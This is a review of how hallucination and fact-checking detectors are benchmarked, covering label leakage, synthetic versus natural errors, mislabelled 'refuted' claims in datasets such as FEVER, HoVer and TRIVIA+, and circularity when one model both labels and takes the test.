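Detectors that read a model's hidden states take no evidence as input, but a benchmark can still accidentally reveal the correct label to them. *PARALLAX* tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. Four of these datasets include both a correct answer and a hallucinated one in the prompt. The other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, do not include such a pair. For those, a model answered freely and its answers were labelled afterwards.

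The paper's text baseline measures how similar the wording of the hallucinated answer is to that of the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Dataset | Both answers in prompt | Text baseline | SAPLMA | DRIFT | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
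| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Legal cases | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| RAGTruth | No | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best evidence that HaluEval's format inflates scores comes from *PARALLAX*'s own method, DRIFT, a classifier based on how hidden states change from one layer to another. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 when the prompt contained both answers, but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the dataset's questions. Two other methods scored a perfect 1.00 on HaluEval and MedHallu, and *PARALLAX* attributes both results to the format.

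The text baseline is weaker evidence because it needs the reference answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. A detector with a similar AUROC therefore didn't necessarily use the same differences in wording. Such differences also don't help every detector. SAPLMA did little better than chance on HaluEval, where the text baseline was almost perfect.

*PARALLAX* reports that only SAPLMA, DRIFT and a variant of DRIFT consistently beat chance on both TruthfulQA and HaluBench. All three detectors learn from labelled examples. The paper tested them on twelve open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.879 on HaluBench, while on TruthfulQA SAPLMA averaged 0.706 and DRIFT averaged 0.669. SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.557 and 0.539 on the two datasets.

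The general warning about formats is better supported than these rankings, because some of the paper's numbers conflict. According to the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. In one figure, the text baseline scores near 0.50 on both datasets without paired answers, but in the table it scores 0.77 on HaluBench. If 0.77 is right, wording alone reveals a good deal about which HaluBench answers are hallucinated, and may account for some of the 0.91 score.

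The test may also have been unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which has to be run with the model that made the error. Each dataset has one fixed set of labels for all twelve models, so the models were apparently given existing answers instead of generating their own.

SAPLMA also transferred poorly between models in a pilot study for *CHORD* (2026), where it and two similar detectors worked well on the model they were trained on but fell almost to chance on others. By contrast, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports AUROCs typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on other models' text. The two results are probably compatible, because in the 2025 study the model the detector was trained on also processed the other models' answers. *CHORD* attributes the failures to differences between models' internal representations, which don't arise when one model processes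 all the text.

### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

*Mycelium* sorts benchmarks by how their errors arose. Models make *natural* errors while doing an ordinary task. They make *semi-natural* errors under conditions that make mistakes more likely. One benchmark, for instance, withholds the text a model needs to answer a question. A person or a program creates *synthetic* errors on purpose, as in FEVER.

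The middle category is useful because it covers several datasets that look natural at first, such as AutoHall and the Japanese benchmark by Niwa and colleagues. The mix of errors in these datasets may differ from what ordinary users see.

*Mycelium* expresses a detector's score as a formula with both the detector $d$ and the benchmark $B$ in it:

$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat\ell,\ell)\right],\qquad \hat\ell=\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big)$$

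The detector receives an input $x$, a model's output $y$ and whatever evidence $E$ the benchmark provides. $\Pi$ converts its response into the benchmark's format, for example by applying a threshold. The metric $\mu_B$ compares the result with the correct label $\ell$, and the score is the average over the benchmark's examples, $D_B$. (This fits accuracy better than AUROC, which compares pairs of examples.)

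$D_B$ depends on how the errors were made. Replacing a benchmark's altered sentences with natural errors can change the same detector's score a lot. The formula doesn't give the size of that change, so it has to be measured.

### From constructed errors to natural ones

*HalluPeer* (2026) measures this directly for false statements in peer reviews of scientific papers. It trained detectors on reviews into which a language model had inserted errors, then tested them on 1,161 authentic reviews from a different conference, in which annotators had found 20 genuine hallucinations. The best detector reported, based on Qwen3-32B, caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%.

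Catching all 20 errors is encouraging, but the sample is small. A detector that catches only 86% of such errors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. The false alarms are also a serious problem. If their rate applies to the roughly 1,140 reviews without an error, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its flags were correct.

*HalluPeer* also checked whether its detectors had merely learned the style of the model that inserted the errors. Inserting errors with two other models changed the main F1 score by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. However, all three models followed the same procedure, so the check doesn't rule out giveaways that the procedure creates.

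*Lost in Speech* (2026) found a giveaway of this kind in a dataset of news articles. People wrote all the true articles and a language model wrote all the false ones, so a detector could succeed just by recognising machine-written text. Two detectors trained on this data still did as well or better on false articles written by people, where recognising machine-written text doesn't help.

The researchers then had a model rewrite 290 true articles without changing any facts. One detector, ReMBERT, flagged 35.2% of the originals and all of the rewrites. The other, mDeBERTa, flagged 58.6% of the rewrites but 89.3% of the machine-written false articles, so it was still responding partly to the content.

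ReMBERT shows why one successful transfer test isn't enough. It did well on false articles written by people, but it would be useless for checking a chatbot's answers, because they are all machine-written and it would probably flag every one.

### The case for constructed errors

The main argument for using constructed errors is that natural ones are scarce. The reviews that *HalluPeer* used contained one natural error for every 58 reviews, and people had to read every review to find them. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of machine translation, also calls the shortage of labelled natural errors a major obstacle, although it cites earlier arguments that synthetic errors are fundamentally different from real ones.

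Researchers who insert errors on purpose know where each one is and what the correct version was. They can also make equal numbers of each type, including types that are rare but harmful, and control how hard the errors are to spot. Changing the year the bridge opened from 1937 to 1837 makes an easy test, while changing it to 1933 makes a harder one. Researchers who use natural errors are limited to the types and difficulty they find.

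Test builders can also construct pairs of examples that are almost identical but have opposite verdicts, as in VitaminC. Natural errors rarely come in such pairs. The pairs may be the best argument for constructed data, since training on them made models respond more to the evidence.

The labels still require human checking, though. In a trial batch for *ReFACT*, annotators rejected more than 40% of the alterations because they were implausible, weren't false, or were unsuitable for some other reason.

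### Checks for a new benchmark

The easiest check is a claim-only baseline, in which a model judges each claim without seeing the evidence. The model should be about as capable as the detectors under test. If it scores near chance, the claims contain no giveaways that such a model can learn. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may be picking up on suspicious phrases or may already know whether the claims are true. Repeating the test with claims about events after the model's training ended would help to separate the two. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends similar baselines, including naive and simple linear classifiers, for detectors that read hidden states.

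Swapping the evidence tests more directly whether a detector uses what it is given. The strictest scoring counts a claim as correct only if the detector gets the verdict right with both the original and the swapped evidence. A detector that ignores the evidence then scores zero instead of 50%. This test doesn't apply to methods like SelfCheckGPT, which take no evidence. For those methods, a benchmark can include true statements rewritten in the same way as the false ones, as *Lost in Speech* did.

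Neither check shows how well a detector will catch the errors that models make in use. To measure that, a benchmark needs natural errors that nobody has used for training or for choosing thresholds. Researchers would need roughly 250 of them to measure a recall of about 80% to within 5 percentage points. At the rate in the *HalluPeer* sample, finding that many would mean reading more than 14,000 reviews.

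## How often the refutation itself is wrong

Claim-only baselines and swapped evidence can reveal that a detector ignores the evidence, but both methods rely on the benchmark's labels being correct. The label "refuted" is correct only if the evidence is true, concerns the same thing and the same time as the claim, and contradicts it. Researchers' estimates of how often labels fail to meet such conditions vary widely.

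Each condition can fail for the Golden Gate Bridge:

- A travel site gives the opening year as 1939 by mistake, which appears to refute the true claim that the bridge opened in 1937.
- A page dates the opening of San Francisco's great new bridge to November 1936, but it is about the Bay Bridge.
- An annotator uses a newspaper article from April 1937, when the bridge was still closed, against the claim that the bridge is open to traffic.
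- The claim gives the opening date as May 28, 1937, and a page gives May 27. Both are right, because pedestrians could cross a day before cars.

### Contradicted or merely unsettled

Annotators often disagree about whether evidence contradicts a claim. *HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of about 26,000 claims that take up to four Wikipedia articles to check. Crowd workers turned question–answer pairs into claims and lengthened some by replacing a name with a description, so that "Patrick Carpentier" became the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season. People and a program then altered some of the claims, and five annotators chose among FEVER's three verdicts.

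As a check, another annotator labelled 100 claims and matched the majority verdict on only 63. When Jiang and colleagues merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported", matches rose to 90. So 27 of the 37 disagreements were about whether the evidence contradicted the claim or was insufficient to judge it. They had also discarded 2,222 claims on which the five annotators split two, two and one, so the 63% excludes the most divisive cases.

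One of their examples is the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. The evidence is that the English director Christopher Nolan made *The Dark Knight* in 2010. "English" conflicts with "American", but Bale could have made another film that year with an American. Long claims invite this mistake because the evidence can conflict with one detail without settling the whole claim. (*The Dark Knight* actually came out in 2008, so the evidence in the example is false as well.)

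HoVer kept the merged label, which was reasonable for a dataset meant mainly to test retrieval. But a merged label can hide differences between detectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* introduced TRIVIA+, a benchmark that labels contradicted and unmentioned content separately. On TRIVIA+, one version of SelfCheckGPT caught 87% of the answers that contradicted their source but only 59% of those that added to it. The other five detectors showed no statistically significant difference between the two types.

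Written guidelines don't always settle whether a source contradicts an answer. In an example from the TRIVIA+ guidelines, an answer gives Bank of America's share price on August 8, 2024 as 39.53, and the source is a page from August 1 with the same figure. Under the guidelines, annotators should mark this answer "contradicted", but "not mentioned" seems the better label because a page from August 1 contains nothing about the price a week later.

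### Rechecking the labels

A recheck of FEVER gave a more reassuring result, though it warrants caution. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports on a competition in which 23 teams submitted systems. Volunteers then examined evidence for 618 claims that the systems had found but the dataset lacked. Only 3 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted" had the wrong verdict, but 87 labelled "not enough information" needed a new one. The new evidence supported 44 of them and refuted 43.

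The organisers drew the 618 claims from 18,846 on which at least one system had failed, and favoured those on which many had. A system could fail even with the right verdict if its evidence was incomplete. Because the sample isn't random, neither 3 in 618 nor 87 in 618 is an error rate for FEVER as a whole.

The recheck was also better at finding contradictions the original annotators had missed than at finding wrong "refuted" labels. The volunteers judged newly found sentences, and their task didn't include checking whether the original refuting sentences really refuted the claim, which is where HoVer's annotators disagreed. The results therefore reveal more about FEVER's coverage, which lacked at least those 43 refuted claims, than about whether its "refuted" labels are sound.

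Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for wrong labels of every kind in four of the datasets whose labels *TRUE* had converted to "consistent" and "inconsistent". Four language models together relabelled 160 examples from each dataset. Where their combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label. The original label was wrong for 8.1% of the VitaminC examples, and for between 6.2% and 21.2% of the examples from each of the other three datasets. In one case the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, yet the original label for "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent".

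Because the samples are small, the rate for all of VitaminC could be as low as 4.4%. But nobody checked the examples on which the models agreed with the original label, so any errors there remain. The two-way labels also don't show how many of the mistakes were false contradictions.

Bang and colleagues audited TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using the results of one model, Llama-3.1-405B. They found that the benchmark had marked the model wrong on more than 200 items, about a quarter of the test set, where its answer could have been right.

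This doesn't mean that a quarter of the answer key is wrong. The usual scoring method takes a fixed list of answers and counts the one the model gives the highest probability as its choice. An answer can win because its tone suits the model, whatever its content. When Bang and colleagues let the model write freely, its replies were often sensible. Asked who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", it replied that people often attribute the line to Sigmund Freud but there is no solid evidence he said it. The key's correct answer is that nobody knows, and the model got no credit.

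Some answers in the key are wrong or out of date. According to the key, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. Thailand decriminalised cannabis after the benchmark came out and later reversed the decision, so for a while the key would have contradicted a true answer. The audit doesn't report how many of the 200 items have a bad answer in the key and how many are affected only by the scoring method.

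### When pages disagree

False evidence is easiest to notice when another page contradicts it. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConfRAG, a dataset of such conflicts. It contains 1,814 questions likely to divide internet users, each with up to ten web pages. GPT-4o extracted an answer and reasons from every page and grouped the pages that agreed. Two people reviewed each grouping, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.642.

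Pages contradicted one another on 57.2% of the questions. The rate is presumably lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose controversial ones.

Three pages disagree about whether people with a cold should avoid dairy products. One recommends avoiding them because a protein in milk can increase mucus, while the other two find no need to. A benchmark that marks a claim "refuted" if any page contradicts it would give that label to both the claim that people with colds should avoid dairy and the claim that they needn't, so at least one of the labels would be wrong.

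Searching more pages makes a wrong refutation more likely. If each page has an independent 2% chance of wrongly contradicting a true claim, the chance that at least one of ten pages does so is $1-0.98^{10}$, or 18%. Ravishankara's FVA-RAG has this weakness because it rejects a draft based on one passage. Following the majority of pages isn't reliable either, because many may have copied the same mistake. Annotators have to consider where each page got its information. If they still can't decide, a label for conflicting evidence, like the one in AVeriTeC, is more accurate than "refuted".

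ConfRAG avoids choosing a winner. A model receives five of the pages and the number of different answers they contain. It then has to group the pages, state each group's answer and give the reasons. These are the scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1, with people tested on 150 of the questions:

| | Grouping pages | Stating the answers | Giving the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 |
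| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 |
| People | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 |

Both models date from early 2025. The gap in grouping scores overstates how poorly they group pages, because a grouping that lists a page twice or leaves one out scores zero. GPT-4.1 made such mistakes in 24% of cases, and without those zeros its average would be about 0.61. Even people score low on answers and reasons, partly because the scoring relies on exact keywords and can miss a good paraphrase.

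### Errors after the evidence has arrived

If a detector disagrees with a "refuted" label, either one could be wrong, and an accuracy score doesn't show which. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, from November 2026, traces the errors by dividing a fact-checking system into parts and recording what evidence reaches each one. *Retrieval* finds passages, *search control* determines what to search for and when to stop, and *judgement* turns the passages into a verdict. The paper used a 9-billion-parameter model to check 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC.

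The system first searched tiny collections that contained only the annotators' evidence. A single search found all of this evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of those claims wrong, although the judge had all the evidence for 56 of them. More elaborate methods of controlling the search used two to nine times as many model calls without improving accuracy.

The system clearly caused some of these errors. In five cases, the judge reasoned correctly that a claim was refuted but entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check detected the inconsistency and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

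In other cases, the label is debatable. FEVER counts the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film as refuted because a sentence in the evidence calls it science fiction. The judge chose "not enough information". A film can be both horror and science fiction, so the judge's verdict looks more defensible than the label under FEVER's own guidelines.

The paper also gave identical evidence to ten judges, which answered "not enough information" for 8% to 38% of the 215 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted". At least seven judges gave that answer for 26 of the claims. Doubtful labels, a weakness the models share, or gaps in the evidence could explain this. The paper didn't check for such gaps in this test.

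The system then searched all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, large archives of web pages. Accuracy fell by 19 percentage points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. Of the 128 Wikipedia claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", the system got 101 right with either collection. But of the 65 labelled "not enough information", the number it got right fell from 49 to 14, mostly because it now answered "supported" or "refuted".

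This may have happened because the judge is too ready to reach a verdict once it has a relevant page, in which case the labels could still be right. Abstaining was easy with the tiny collections, which contained nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 claims. Or the larger search may have found evidence that the annotators missed, as happened with the 87 claims in the FEVER recheck, in which case some labels could be wrong. The paper doesn't examine the new verdicts, so it's unclear how much each explanation contributes.

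### What wrong labels do to scores

Suppose a benchmark has 500 claims labelled "refuted" and 500 labelled "supported". The "supported" labels are all correct, but 10% of the "refuted" ones are wrong, so 50 of those claims are true. A perfect detector flags the 450 false claims and passes everything else. Its measured recall is 450/500, or 90%, and its measured accuracy is 95%. More generally, if a share $w$ of the "refuted" labels is wrong, a perfect detector scores

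$$\text{recall}=1-w\qquad\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{w}{2}$$

(The AUROC assumes that the detector gives all true claims the same score, so that ties count as half.)

A detector can exceed 90% recall on this benchmark only by flagging some of the true claims that the annotators mislabelled as false. For example, a detector might miss 18 of the 450 false claims but flag 40 of the 50 mislabelled true ones because it misreads evidence much as the annotators did. Its measured recall would be (432 + 40)/500, or 94.4%, which is higher than the 90% a perfect detector would score.

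An error rate of 10% is plausible when a model supplies the labels. The human expert who reviewed *LLMpedia*'s model judge rejected 18% of its "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia. If a benchmark's "refuted" labels had that error rate, a perfect detector would score a recall of only 82%.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* measured the effect of bad labels by deliberately adding errors to the labels in TRIVIA+. The dataset has 3,224 model answers to questions with source texts attached, some of them very long. People labelled the answers sentence by sentence, and an answer counted as a hallucination if the source contradicted or didn't mention even one of its claims. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers combined up to six votes per sentence.

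In one test they flipped 15% of the final labels at random. If a detector's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the labels is flipped, its measured accuracy should be

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

The second term accounts for wrong verdicts that count as right because the label is also wrong. By this formula, a language-model judge with an accuracy of 0.749 should score 0.674, and it scored 0.664.

The researchers also introduced more realistic errors by replacing 15% of the final labels with dissenting annotators' votes. The judge's accuracy then fell only to between 0.707 and 0.724. This is probably because people and models have trouble with the same answers, so more of the judge's mistakes matched the wrong labels. Realistic label errors can therefore be harder to notice from a score than random ones.

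Bad labels did modest harm in training. The F1 of a detector trained on all the labels fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the type of error. The F1 of a judge given only three labelled examples in its prompt hardly changed. Random flips led to the lowest F1, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction that realistic errors are more harmful than random ones.

### When one model sets and takes the test

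The researchers also had the language-model judge label TRIVIA+ itself. Its labels agreed with the human ones for 74.9% of answers. Tested against its own labels, the judge would score 100%, however many of them were wrong. Detectors closely related to it benefit almost as much, as these accuracies show:

| Detector | Human labels | The judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.757 | 0.747 |
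| The judge with three examples added | 0.738 | 0.930 |
| The judge with an improved prompt | 0.718 | 0.913 |
| Detector trained on human labels | 0.727 | 0.685 |

SelfCheckGPT is the most accurate of the four when scored against human labels, but it is 18 points behind the version with three examples when scored against the judge's labels.

This happens because the two make many of the same mistakes. The judge is wrong on 25.1% of answers by the human labels, and the version with three examples on 26.2%, but the two disagree on only 7%. So they must make the same mistake on (25.1 + 26.2 − 7)/2, or about 22%, of all answers. For every 100 answers, roughly 22 of the second version's 26 errors therefore count as correct when scored against the judge's labels.

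Refuted claims can have the same problem. A model that confuses the Bay Bridge with the Golden Gate Bridge will wrongly label the claim that the Golden Gate opened in 1937 as "refuted". If the same model is then tested as a detector and repeats the mistake, its answer will be scored as correct. Using a different model for the labels helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and models often make the same ones.

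A milder form of circularity can arise when models help clean a benchmark. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including HoVer, and had four large models check them. People then inspected the 344 examples where a model disagreed with the label and three automatic reviews approved its reasoning. They found that 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of the whole collection) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%).

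The researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. This cut the claims labelled "not supported" by their source from 869 to 693 and raised those labelled "supported" from 872 to 897. So the "not supported" labels were less reliable, at least among the problems this method could find. However, those labels cover claims that lack support in the source as well as claims the source contradicts.

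Cleaning the data also changed the ranking of detectors. MiniCheck, the small specialised model, fell from second place to fifth out of nine, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Seo, Han and colleagues excluded the four models that had checked the labels from this ranking, and people made every final decision, which avoids the most direct circularity. But people inspected a label only when a large general-purpose model had disagreed with it. MiniCheck's verdicts never led to an inspection, so some of its fall may come from how the researchers searched for errors. Having people recheck a random sample of labels, without seeing any model's verdict, would avoid this bias.
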